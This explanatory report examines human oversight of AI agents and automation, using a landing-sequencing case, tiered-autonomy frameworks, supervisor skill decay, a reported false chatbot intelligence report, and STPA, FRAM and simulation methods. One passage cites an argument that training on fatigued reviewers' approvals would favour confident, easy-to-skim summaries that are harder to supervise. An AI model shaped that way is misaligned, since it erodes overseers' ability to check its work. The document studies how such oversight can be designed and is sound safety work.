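The landing AI can do only a few things, such as recommend an order or issue a speed. An agent built on a language model gets a goal and chooses its own steps and software tools. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that nobody can list all of its possible action sequences and failures in advance, because developers build such agents to work without step-by-step instructions. Designers therefore have to run trials to estimate how often an agent will ask for approval and how long each review will take.

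The trials should record the spread of review times as well as the average. An agent's request to read a file takes a moment to approve, but a request to change a customer database may take much longer. Suppose 90 percent of reviews take 1 minute and 10 percent take 31 minutes. The average is still 4 minutes, but with five agents the average wait rises from 8 minutes to 24, because short requests wait behind long ones.

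The ability of these agents also varies from task to task, so one level of supervision won't suit all their work. Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, proposes the Human-AI Integration Framework, a set of rules for office teams that share work with AI, particularly software teams. The team rates each type of task on four points:

- how well defined the task is;
- how easily someone can verify the result;
- how much harm an error would do;
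- how well the AI has done on this type of task so far.

An AI starts as "unproven" on each new type of task, however capable it is elsewhere. The ratings then determine how much autonomy it gets.

| Tier | What the AI does | What people check |
|---|---|---|
| AI-restricted | Nothing | Not applicable |
| 1. Assisted | Helps a person who does the work | The work, as they do it |
| 2. Supervised | Produces the output | All of it, before delivery |
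| 3. Autonomous, monitored | Produces the output | A sample afterwards, starting at 20 percent |
| 4. Autonomous, bounded | Works independently within set limits | Exceptions, with periodic audits |

For a well-defined, easily verified task on which the AI has a long record of good work, the framework allows tier 4 if errors do little harm but only tier 2 if they could do a lot. If a task is poorly defined or hard to verify and errors could be very harmful, the framework requires people to do it without AI.

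The AI needs at least three work cycles with few errors to move from tier 1 to tier 2, five more to reach tier 3 and another eight to reach tier 4. It is demoted immediately after a critical error or when the team lacks the capacity to check its work, and any team member can trigger the demotion. Each output has a named human owner, who needs enough time, skill and authority to reject it. The team also has to plan time for reviews, which at tier 2 take 30 to 60 percent of the effort a person would have needed to do the task.

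Under these rules, speed instructions to aircraft could never go above tier 2, because an error could be disastrous. The controller would have to check all 90 instructions an hour, but she has time for only 45, so the capacity rule would move the AI down to tier 1, where it only recommends. This is stricter than the earlier proposal to approve a range of routine speeds in advance. It may be too strict for a narrow system that engineers can test thoroughly, but it seems about right for an agent whose possible actions nobody can list.

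Bara has not tested the framework in the field and describes its thresholds as reasoned estimates. The framework also leaves out chains in which one AI agent delegates to another. The table that assigns the tiers covers only 29 of the 36 possible combinations of ratings, not counting the rating for the harm an error would do. For example, it gives no tier for a well-defined and easily verified task on which the AI's record is promising but short.

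### Losing the skill to supervise

A person who passes the skill check when the AI is introduced may fail it a year later. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: operators get less practice as machines do more, yet they must still take over in the rare and difficult cases. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that this irony now applies to AI agents.

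The paper begins with the demands that agents place on their users. Users have to judge whether each of the agent's steps is safe while trying to get a job done, and the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it. After many prompts, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. They also take shortcuts. In one study the paper cites, experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Users also do less of the work themselves, so they gradually lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

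Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could make the AI worse. If developers count approvals as successes when training a system, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. The next version would be harder to supervise.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions, which are harder to follow as they happen. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree but note that explanations can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust, and that no display will help a person who has been approving requests for too many hours.

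The argument is plausible, but much of its evidence is indirect. That evidence comes from older research into automation, developers' own accounts, and early studies of people who use AI for other purposes, such as one that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. None of these sources measures how many errors a supervisor catches before and after a year of overseeing agents. They give good reason to test supervisors regularly, but designers can't use them to predict how quickly supervisors' skill will decline.

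There is also little good evidence on how carefully people approve agents' actions. Mitchell and colleagues report no approval rates, but they suggest watching for signs of inattention, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the work is more complex. A more direct test is to plant known errors. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20, the measured detection rate is 70 percent, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be from about 50 to 85 percent. Employers could misuse such records for surveillance, and reviewers who know about the test may learn to look for planted errors instead of real ones.

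### The false report about a ship

Sometimes a real error tests the reviewers. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story published on 18 September, describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. According to a longer passage from the story, reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), four anonymous sources told CNN that the military planned to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said military aircraft were already in the air.

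The report was false. Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, relays CNN's account of how it was produced. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a chatbot to combine public information with secret signals intelligence about the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the analyst did not notice the error and used AI again to format the report, which looked like any other. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, found the error and called off the boarding.

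CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, adds that the CNN story does not explain exactly how the analyst used the chatbot or how the error came to light. The Jerusalem Post credits an analyst with finding the error, while the passage on Slashdot credits officials. All these accounts depend on CNN's anonymous sources.

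If CNN's account is right, human approval failed at least twice before it worked. The analyst could have rejected the chatbot's conclusion, and commanders could have questioned the report before preparing to act on it. The people who caught the error did so by checking where the claim came from. The commanders seem to have lacked information, since they could not have told from the report's appearance that a chatbot had identified the cargo.

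The reason the analyst missed the error is harder to determine. Keating calls the case an apparent textbook example of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too much. That may be right, but an analyst who lacked the time or knowledge to check the manifest could have made the same mistake. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

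Skills can also be missing for reasons unrelated to AI. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports comments by Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, on a different case. He said targeting had declined as a career over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. A designer therefore shouldn't assume that supervisors had the necessary skill before the AI arrived.

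### Comparing the remedies

Requiring fewer approvals, checking only a sample, and matching the checks to the possible harm all save the reviewer time. Practicing without the AI takes time but maintains skill. This made-up comparison uses the same seven agents, which together make 14 requests an hour, and assumes that two of the 14 could do serious harm.

| Arrangement | Reviews per hour | Reviewer's time per hour | Errors that nobody looks for |
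|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 14 | 56 minutes | None, but a hurried reviewer will miss some |
| Exempt the seven most routine requests | 7 | 28 minutes | All errors in routine requests |
| Check a random 20 percent afterwards | 2.8 | 11 minutes | 80 percent of all errors, including serious ones |
| Approve the two serious requests and sample 20 percent of the rest | 4.4 | 18 minutes | 80 percent of the less serious errors |

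Exempting routine requests may save less time than the table shows, because the remaining requests tend to be harder. If they take 6 minutes each, the reviewer needs 42 minutes an hour instead of 28.

Sampling works well for estimating how often an agent makes mistakes, but it is unreliable for stopping a particular mistake. In an invented example from Bara, a team checks 15 percent of the software tests an AI has written. The two tests it checks are correct, but one outside the sample turns out to be faulty. The team then raises the rate to 25 percent, which would still miss three faulty tests in four.

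Matching the checks to the possible harm makes the best use of the reviewer's time, provided that someone can judge the harm in advance. If nobody can list the actions an agent might take, any unfamiliar type of action should require approval by default. In the ship case, asking a chatbot about a manifest looked like routine research, and the answer became dangerous only when commanders prepared to act on it. People therefore need to reassess an AI's output whenever someone wants to use it for a more serious decision. A rule that nobody may order a boarding without seeing the original evidence about the cargo would probably have exposed the error sooner. Under Bara's framework, the analyst might not have been allowed to use AI for the identification at all, because the cargo was hard to verify and a mistake could have been disastrous.

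Practice without the AI is the only one of these remedies that maintains skill directly. Bara recommends regular work cycles in which people do delegated tasks themselves, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. A reviewer who practises for 4 hours of a 40-hour week has 10 percent less time for reviews. If she had to approve everything from seven agents, she would need 62 minutes of review for each remaining hour, which is impossible. She would need only 20 minutes if checks were matched to the possible harm.

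Neither paper tests these remedies against each other. For the landing system, the controller could approve the unusual speeds, someone else could review a sample of the routine ones after the shift, and she could regularly space arrivals without the AI when traffic is light. Light traffic won't prepare her for the AI failing at the busiest time of day, so she should practise handling that in a simulator.

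## Looking for unsafe combinations of actions

Two aircraft may get too close because of how a controller's and an AI's actions combine, even when the controller has enough time, information and skill to supervise the AI and the AI works as specified. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a similar accident in Moscow in 2012, in which no part of the aircraft had broken. A Tupolev touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. Without that signal, the system would not deploy reverse thrust, a safeguard that prevents its use in the air. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy and applied high engine power, which normally stops the aircraft sooner. Instead, it pushed the aircraft forwards into a highway embankment.

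Traditional hazard analyses mostly look for failing parts and chains of failures. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) also covers accidents like the one in Moscow. It treats an accident as a failure of control, meaning the people and machines that should have kept the system within safe limits did not. Analysts can start before the system exists. They have applied STPA to aircraft, trains and hospital software, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses it to look for ways people could lose control of systems that contain AI.

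### The four steps of STPA

The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. In the landing system, one loss is a collision, and the hazard is two aircraft at the same height less than 5 nautical miles apart.

The second step is to draw the control structure, which shows who directs whom and what feedback they get. STPA calls anything that directs something else a "controller", so the term covers the AI and the supervisor as well as the air traffic controller. This is a simplified structure for the variant in which the AI issues speeds.

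| Agent | What it directs | Feedback it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Whether the AI may issue speeds | Reports from the controller |
| Controller | Pilots, by radio, and the AI, through its screen | Radar, pilots' replies and the AI's display |
| AI | Pilots, through speed instructions | Radar, but not pilots' spoken replies |

Missing feedback can cause odd behaviour far from its source. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose rudder pedals often broke, although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of a real aircraft's nose as it stops, so pilots braked longer and harder than necessary. The best remedy was to improve the software, because stronger pedals or more training would have left the cause in place.

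In the third step, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) lists four types. In the made-up examples here, aircraft B follows aircraft A, and C follows B.

| Type | Example for the action "slow B" |
|---|---|
| The agent does not act | The AI does not slow B while B is catching up with A |
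| The agent acts | The AI slows B while C is close behind |
| The agent acts too early or too late | The AI slows B only after B has come within 5 miles of A |
| The agent stops too soon or continues too long | The AI lets B speed up again while A is still close ahead |

Each entry states the context because slowing an aircraft is dangerous only in some situations. The analyst can turn the entry into a constraint, such as "The AI shall not slow an aircraft if the one behind would then come within 5 nautical miles of it." For teams of people and machines, SERC's *Use of STPA for analyzing information flows in distributed autonomous systems* (2024) recommends also considering missing information and unauthorised transfers of authority.

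The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe action could happen. In an example from Kopeikin and colleagues, software proposes plans for a fleet of uncrewed aircraft and an operator approves them. The unsafe action is approving a plan too late for it to serve the mission. This could happen if the software updates the plan so often that the operator never finishes reviewing it. The landing AI that revises its order every 5 seconds has the same flaw.

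### Why one agent at a time is not enough

In a team, whether one agent's action is safe can depend on what another agent does. Suppose B has to slow down by 20 knots. Sending no instruction is safe for the AI if the controller slows B herself. Telling B to slow by 20 knots is also safe, unless the controller gives the same instruction. B may then slow by 40 knots, and C will start to catch up. An analyst who considers only the AI cannot classify either choice as safe or unsafe.

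A careful analyst can deal with this in ordinary STPA by adding the other agent's behaviour to the context, for example "when the controller has already slowed B", but Kopeikin and colleagues think analysts need more guidance to cover such cases systematically. An earlier thesis, *Application of STPA to the integration of multiple control systems* (2014), developed a way to look for conflicts between controllers and tried it on three driver assistance systems. It found conflicts that would have prevented the three systems from working together on the road.

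A person and a machine can also give conflicting instructions. MIT's list of STPA publications summarises a thesis by Wataru Suzuki on plans to partly automate Japan's Tokaido high-speed trains. In one of his scenarios, spoken instructions conflict with the signals and delay the driver's response, although nothing has failed. Before the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, an air traffic controller and a cockpit warning system gave the same crew opposite instructions.

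### Nine dynamics of collaborative control

Kopeikin and colleagues identified nine dynamics, or patterns of interaction, that occur when several agents control something together. The definitions below paraphrase theirs, and the landing examples are invented.

| Dynamic | Meaning | Landing example |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | Agents have compatible pictures of the situation | The controller and the AI both have the new aircraft in fourth place |
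| Lateral coordination | Agents coordinate without one commanding the other | The planning controller warns the controller of a busy period |
| Mutually closing control loops | Agents help each other act or get feedback | The AI sends a speed, and the controller tells it that the pilot refused |
| Shared authority | More than one agent may control the same thing | The AI and the controller may both give B a speed |
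| Transfer of authority | Authority passes from one agent to another | The AI gives speed control back when its wind data fail |
| Dynamic authority | An agent's permissions change during operation | The AI may issue speeds in steady traffic but only recommend after an urgent request |
| Dynamic hierarchy | Who directs whom changes | The planning controller directs the controller while the runway is closed |
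| Dynamic membership | Agents join or leave the team | A second controller joins for the evening rush |
| Dynamic connectivity | Links between agents appear or disappear | The planning controller's display loses its connection to the AI |

Several of these can happen at once. If the supervisor stops the AI from issuing speeds, the AI's authority changes, speed control passes to the controller, and the controller has to update her understanding of who is doing what.

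To see how common the dynamics are, Kopeikin and colleagues classified 101 interactions from aerospace systems. These included formation flying, drone light shows, an automatic system that stops aircraft from hitting the ground, and a ground station that would assist an airline pilot flying alone. They also recorded the structure of each interaction, including whether the agents are peers and whether engineers designed them together. The landing AI and an aircraft's flight computer, for example, would probably come from different companies and interact only in operation.

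Designers were using or proposing all nine dynamics. Systems not yet in service tended to have more of them per interaction than those already in service. Kopeikin and colleagues warn that the sample does not represent all systems. In the NASA paper *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025) explain that most of the examples came from research on teaming, which would naturally favour elaborate teamwork. Proposed systems also have not had to pass certification, and may become simpler before they do. The classification is still a good reason for a hazard analysis that can handle all nine dynamics, but it cannot show how quickly aerospace systems are becoming more complex.

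### Sixteen combinations and eight orderings

Kopeikin's 2024 MIT thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, extends STPA into the STPA-Teaming method. The analyst looks for unsafe combinations of control actions, including gaps, where nobody does what is needed, and overlaps, where several agents do it at once. The method also covers bad transfers and mismatches in authority.

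In a hypothetical case, an urgent aircraft needs a place between aircraft A and B. Either slowing B or speeding up A by 20 knots would make enough room, and both the AI and the controller are allowed to make either change. Other aircraft are close behind B and close ahead of A, so slowing B twice or speeding up A twice would be dangerous.

With two agents and two actions, there are four yes-or-no choices and 2⁴ = 16 combinations.

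| | Controller does neither | Controller slows B | Controller speeds up A | Controller does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI does neither** | Gap | Safe | Safe | More room than needed |
| **AI slows B** | Safe | Overlap | More room than needed | Overlap |
| **AI speeds up A** | Safe | More room than needed | Overlap | Overlap |
| **AI does both** | More room than needed | Overlap | Overlap | Overlap |

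One combination is a gap and seven are overlaps. The other eight are safe, although four of them change both speeds unnecessarily. No row or column is safe throughout, so neither agent has a choice that is safe regardless of what the other does.

Timing matters too, because a speed restriction lasts until someone lifts it. The AI can act on B while the controller acts on A, or the other way round. In each case, the analyst considers the AI starting or ending its action before the controller starts or ends theirs. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 orderings. These are the four in which the AI acts on B.

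| The AI first... | Then the controller... | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Starts slowing B | Starts speeding up A | Safe |
| Starts slowing B | Stops speeding up A | Safe while B stays slow |
| Stops slowing B | Starts speeding up A | Unsafe, because nobody is protecting the gap in between |
| Stops slowing B | Stops speeding up A | Safe only if she started before the AI stopped and the urgent aircraft no longer needs the room |

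The third row shows a bad transfer, in which the AI stops keeping the gap open before the controller has taken over the job. Two pilots exchanging the flight controls avoid this by both holding them for a moment.

The analyst turns each problem into a requirement.

| Problem | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Gap | "When an aircraft receives a place in the sequence, the screen shall show which agent is making room for it, and shall alert the controller if neither has acted within 10 seconds." |
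| Overlap | "If radar shows an aircraft changing speed without an instruction from the AI, the AI shall send it no speed until the controller confirms who is directing it." |
| Bad transfer | "The AI shall not lift a speed restriction that protects a gap until the controller confirms that another instruction is protecting it." |

The overlap requirement helps when the controller forgets to press "take", but the AI and the controller could still give the same instruction within a few seconds of each other, because radar takes time to show a change in speed.

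The analyst also has to explain how each combination could arise, because the same overlap can have different causes. In STPA-Teaming, the analyst starts with each agent's reasoning, then considers the nine dynamics, and finally looks at other causes such as faulty feedback. Suppose the supervisor has just allowed the AI to issue speeds, but the controller does not notice and slows B herself. Her reasoning is sound, but it relies on the outdated assumption that the AI is only recommending speeds. Requiring her to acknowledge the change would help. If the overlap instead arose because the AI's messages reached her screen late, requiring an acknowledgement would do little, and engineers would have to fix the connection.

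### Too many combinations to read

Three agents with four actions each have 12 yes-or-no choices, which give 2¹² = 4,096 combinations before the analyst considers any orderings. Reading them at two minutes each would take about 137 hours.

Some of the combinations are impossible. If the four actions are the landing system's four functions, the earlier table of who can do what rules out two of the 12 choices and leaves 1,024 combinations. Reading those would still take 34 hours.

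Kopeikin's algorithm limits the growth in combinations through abstraction, which lets the analyst judge many of them together, and it automates part of the search. According to Neogi and colleagues, the researchers enumerated, refined, pruned and prioritised sets of commands. In a simplified version for the landing system, the analyst could start by considering whether no agent, one agent or several agents take each action. Three possibilities for each of four actions give 3⁴ = 81 patterns, which the analyst could read in under three hours. The pattern in which each action is taken by several agents covers 256 of the original 4,096 combinations. The analyst would name the agents only for patterns that might be unsafe.

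A pattern that looks safe can also include an unsafe case. For example, "one agent spaces the aircraft" would be unsafe if that agent were the AI and its wind data had failed. The analyst therefore has to refine some patterns that look harmless, which reduces the time saved.

### What analysts have found

Kopeikin applied STPA-Teaming to crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together and found causal factors that a previous hazard analysis of the same system had missed. Neogi and colleagues explain that the applications concerned tasks shared by a pilot and an uncrewed aircraft, and that refining the combinations exposed causes that a more abstract analysis would have hidden. This is useful evidence that the extension can add to an existing analysis. However, Kopeikin also developed the method, and a second look at a system may turn up new problems whatever method is used. A stronger test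 would have separate teams analyze the same system, some with the extension and some without it.

Bishop's 2024 thesis, *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System*, also applied the method to aircraft that would exchange data by laser, which requires each to keep pointing at the other. It identified ways to lose the connection through poor coordination as well as through the failure of individual components.

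STPA-Coordination, a separate extension, directs the analyst to nine elements of coordination, including authority, communication, feedback, predictability and common understanding. *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) applied it to teams of people and autonomous systems. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) then used it on observations from a Norwegian military course that certifies drone operators.

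The five-day course combines lessons, simulation and real flights. Operators control up to three drones and alternate between running the mission and looking after the aircraft. The researchers collected voice logs, system messages, observers' notes and debriefs. They focused on two sessions on 1 February 2024. Strong gusts interrupted one, and operators completed the other in poor visibility.

The analysis found three main problems. Operators sometimes could not tell whether a colleague's message was an order or a suggestion from an equal, particularly when they were switching roles, and this delayed tasks. Alerts such as "new detection" sometimes overwhelmed them. They were also unsure which sensors the drones would prioritise and whether a drone would continue its task. Stensrud and colleagues recommended clearer displays of task status and command authority, more scenario-based training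 and stronger fail-safe functions. The first problem could also occur in a landing system if the planning controller sent "new aircraft fourth" without indicating whether it was an instruction.

Real training sessions are a better source than an invented mission, because people behave in ways that analysts may not imagine. Stensrud and colleagues argue that ad hoc methods could not have been as complete, but they did not compare their analysis with another one of the same sessions. An experienced instructor might have noticed the excess alerts without any formal method.

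### Two other ways to analyse the whole system

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) maps how the output of each function affects the others. Analysts use it to look for ordinary variations that reinforce each other. Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) maps networks of tasks, agents and information. Analysts can measure how well connected each part of a network is, or remove a link to see what would happen.

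*Teaming with industrial cobots*, by Adriaensen, Costantino and colleagues, applies FRAM, EAST and STAMP (the accident model behind STPA) to a collaborative robot. The robot has an arm on a mobile platform. An operator holds two handles to guide the arm when lifting heavy objects or drilling into concrete. The platform drives itself between jobs, stays still while the operator lifts, and follows the operator sideways during drilling.

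| Approach | What the analyst draws | What it showed about the robot |
|---|---|---|
| STAMP | Levels of control, with commands going down and feedback coming up | Gripping the handles also affects how the platform moves |
| FRAM | 23 functions and the connections between them | Guiding the arm by hand can affect every other group of functions within two steps |
| EAST | Networks of tasks, agents and information | Managing the robot's modes had the most connections of any task, with ten |

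All three approaches drew attention to the robot's modes. An operator who takes hold of the arm may not realise that this can also change how the platform behaves. Adriaensen and colleagues recommended clear feedback about the mode, and training on how the operator's actions affect it.

The agreement between the approaches is less impressive than it looks, because the same researchers built all three models of the same imagined scenario and invented its rules for changing modes. They had no performance data from the robot and relied on their own engineering knowledge instead of consulting operators. They published the STPA analysis separately, so the paper compares FRAM and EAST with STPA's control structure but not with the full method. Adriaensen and colleagues present the study as a demonstration, and it does show that the three approaches give different views of one system.

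For the landing system, FRAM could show how a slightly slow pilot reply, a slightly long review and a slightly stronger tailwind, each normal on its own, combine to close a gap. EAST could show that spoken fuel reports reach the AI only through the controller, and an analyst could remove that link to trace which decisions would suffer. Neither method leads to a safety constraint as directly as STPA, because analysts have to work out what to change from the finished FRAM or EAST model. STPA is therefore a better starting point for this project. FRAM and EAST would be worth the extra work if the project's analysts could not explain a problem they had seen in practice.

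### Objections to STPA

The results depend on the analyst, who decides which agents to include and has to imagine the scenarios. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, advises that people need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. He has developed a more formal way to write scenarios, partly to make the results depend less on the analyst. Its other aims include helping beginners who get stuck and making gaps easier to find (Thomas, 2025, *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*). A project could check how much the analyst matters by having two people analyse the same handoff separately. If each found 20 scenarios and only 12 matched, the project would have 28 different scenarios and good reason to suspect there were more.

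STPA also gives no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas reply that probabilities suit parts that fail at random, and that software and people do not fail at random. They add that calculated probabilities can be badly wrong. The manufacturer of one aircraft battery had estimated that cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

That example is a good reason to distrust a precise figure, but engineers still have to set priorities. If a landing project has time to fix only three of ten hazards before a trial, knowing that all ten are unsafe does not help much. As Neogi and colleagues note, aircraft certification rules also limit how often equipment may enter states that could cause the loss of the aircraft, and STPA cannot show that a design meets such a limit. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk* (2021) suggests using the effectiveness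 of the safeguards in place of probability. A design that makes an overlap impossible would then rank above one that only warns about it. This helps a project compare remedies, but it does not estimate how often the hazard would occur.

Completeness is a harder problem. Leveson and Thomas state that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes the others found and many more, at much lower cost. They are among the method's main proponents, and finding more causes than other methods does not mean STPA finds them all. MIT's publication list describes a 2024 evaluation in which experts from aviation authorities and NASA tried STPA on real systems and identified benefits and limitations. That evaluation was more independent, although Thomas was one of the report's authors.

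The list of 16 combinations is complete only for the two agents and two actions that the analyst chose. It omits, for example, the possibility that B's pilot slows down without being told to. Adding the pilots as a third agent would raise the number to 2⁶ = 64, but the list would still omit events such as a strong gust of wind. Neogi and colleagues conclude that nobody has found a way to guarantee that new kinds of human-machine team won't produce unpleasant surprises. They want pilots to have the awareness, time and skill to deal with such surprises. The landing controller needs the same, so she should be able to take back speed control even in situations that the analysis classified as safe.

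## Simulating the design by computer

Hazard analysis can show that two agents slowing the same aircraft would be dangerous, but not how often their work would lead them to do it. A computational simulation, in which software models both the people and the machines, can run the same busy hour hundreds of times before anyone builds the AI. It can also show sudden bursts of work, which queueing estimates average out. The difficult part is deciding how the simulated people should behave, so some researchers start by simulating the work without the behaviour.

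### Separating the work from the agents

Work Models that Compute is an open-source simulation platform that describes work separately from the agents who do it, so a designer can reassign a task without rewriting it. *Work models that compute to describe multiagent concepts of operation* (2014) defines the platform's building blocks. A resource is a fact about the environment, such as an aircraft's speed. An action is a piece of work that reads some resources and changes others. Decision actions select between strategies, and functions group actions under larger purposes, much as an abstraction hierarchy does.

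This is how one action might look for the landing system, with invented details.

| Property | Value |
|---|---|
| Action | Send a speed to aircraft B |
| Reads | Positions, speeds and the landing order in force |
| Changes | B's assigned speed |
| Next due | When B could first need another speed |
| Priority | High |
| Done by | AI |
| Answered for by | Controller |

The software keeps all the actions in a list, ordered by when they are next due. It passes the first one to its agent, works out when that action will be due again, and puts it back in the list. In Johnson's cockpit model, for example, the time until a forward-looking pilot next checks progress towards a waypoint is the distance to the waypoint divided by the aircraft's maximum speed, so the checks become more frequent as the aircraft approaches. A landing model could divide the spare distance between two aircraft by the fastest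 speed at which one might catch up with the other. At a closing speed of 60 knots, the next check would be due in a minute if there were 1 nautical mile to spare, or in 15 seconds if there were a quarter of a mile.

To test another allocation, the designer changes "done by" from the AI to the controller and runs the same traffic again. Since nothing else has changed, any difference in the results comes from the allocation.

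The software logs when each action happens and which agent does it. It also logs each time an agent needs information that another agent has set, because someone will have to communicate it. If one agent does an action and another is responsible for it, the software adds a monitoring action for the responsible agent. A mismatch between authority and responsibility therefore appears in the log as extra work at particular times.

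### Eight metrics

Johnson's report proposes eight metrics for comparing allocations and tries them on the four cockpits whose mismatches it counted. The simulations combined the four cockpits with four scenarios, three styles of pilot behaviour and three limits on how many actions a pilot could handle at once, giving 144 combinations.

| Metric | What the simulation measures | Result for the four cockpits |
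|---|---|---|
| Workload | Number of actions, the time they take, and periods when the person is at the limit | The pilot was busy for about as long in the most automated cockpit as in the most manual one |
| Coherency | How far each agent's functions form a complete role | Lowest in the most automated cockpit and in one that mixed manual and automatic control |
| Authority-responsibility mismatches | Mismatched functions and the monitoring they cause | Increased with automation |
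| Interruptions | How often the automation interrupts the person | About five times as many in two of the cockpits as in the other two |
| Automation's limits | Time the automation spends in conditions it cannot handle | Less when the pilot planned ahead |
| Human adaptation | Whether the design suits a person who is planning, following a routine or just reacting | No display suited a pilot who was just reacting |
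| Stability of the person's work | Share of actions the person could not predict | Most predictable in the most manual cockpit |
| Mission performance | Results such as landing time and missed altitude restrictions | Pilots did better in rapid descents, and automation did better in an unexpected tailwind |

*Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014), a journal article on the same eight metrics, warns that improving one may worsen another. For example, the most manual cockpit made the pilot's work most predictable but performed less well in the tailwind.

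With a tailwind, a pilot who planned ahead in the most manual cockpit surprisingly missed more altitude restrictions than one who only reacted. Johnson suspects that the cause was the simulated air traffic control, a script that cleared the aircraft to descend at fixed times. The tailwind brought the aircraft to its cleared altitude early, so it had to fly level until the script issued the next clearance, and by then it was too close to the next waypoint to descend in time. A real controller would probably have cleared it sooner. A landing simulation could go wrong in the same way if its pilots or planning controller followed a fixed script.

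The autopilot model had already been used and validated in studies with people, but the researchers assumed the pilot's priorities and limits (3, 7 or 50 actions at once). Johnson considers the metrics validated to the extent that they detected problems already known from research. The researchers designed the scenarios to exercise particular metrics, so this is evidence that the metrics can detect such problems, but not that they predict how real pilots will perform. Johnson therefore recommends comparing the results with how people perform in simulators. The report also suggests using the platform for teams of people and robots.

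### Three aircraft approaching Schiphol

The 2015 study by Ijtsma and colleagues is close to the running case. It simulated three aircraft arriving at Schiphol, one from the west and two from the east, whose paths later merged. The second eastern aircraft flew 60 seconds behind the first. The simulation could include an unexpected request for the western aircraft to land first, perhaps because it was a medical flight. The other two then had to fit in behind it.

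The four agents were three flight crews and one air traffic controller. The researchers divided the work into eight blocks and shared them between air and ground in five ways.

| Allocation | Blocks held by the crews | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 |
| 2 | Vertical profile control, lateral control and aircraft configuration | 3 |
| 3 | The same, plus speed control | 4 |
| 4 | The same, plus management of the lateral profile | 5 |
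| 5 | All blocks, including management of the vertical profile, speed and unusual situations | 8 |

The controller held the rest. Authority and responsibility could each follow any of the five allocations, which gave 25 combinations. For example, the crews might perform all eight blocks while the controller was responsible for five of them.

Each allocation adds blocks to the one before it, so the number of mismatched blocks is the difference between the number the crews perform and the number they are accountable for.

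| Blocks the crews perform | Crews answer for 0 | For 3 | For 4 | For 5 | For 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Five of the 25 combinations have no mismatch, and two have eight. These counts don't yet measure workload, because a crew may adjust its speed dozens of times but lower the landing gear only once, so a mismatch over speed would cause far more monitoring. The grid also doesn't show who does the monitoring. In one of the combinations with eight mismatches, the controller has to monitor three crews, while in the other each crew monitors the controller's work on its own aircraft.

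In the simulation, the crews had more tasks to perform as they gained authority, and the controller had fewer. But because of the monitoring, an agent's total load depended more on responsibility than on authority, as mentioned earlier. This does not follow from the grid. If monitoring a block took as much work as performing it, a crew that performed three blocks and was responsible for eight would have eight blocks of work, and so would a crew that performed eight and was responsible for three. The result must therefore depend on something the grid leaves out, such as how many monitoring actions each mismatch causes.

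However, agents needed the most information from each other for their own tasks when authority was split fairly evenly between air and ground. An agent that did everything needed no information from the others. A designer who divides the work evenly to balance the load may therefore increase the need for communication.

The controller's work also came in bursts. In one combination, the controller's tasks peaked between 350 and 480 seconds into the run, and heavy monitoring began at about 100, 180 and 480 seconds.

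The agents in this study were designed to act immediately, make no mistakes and monitor every action they were responsible for. The monitoring actions were placeholders that the simulation counted but that had no effect. Because the agents were perfect, the study is a good test for ruling designs out but a poor one for approving them. If even a perfect controller would have to do two things at once, better training will not help. However, a workload that a perfect controller can handle may be too much for a real one.

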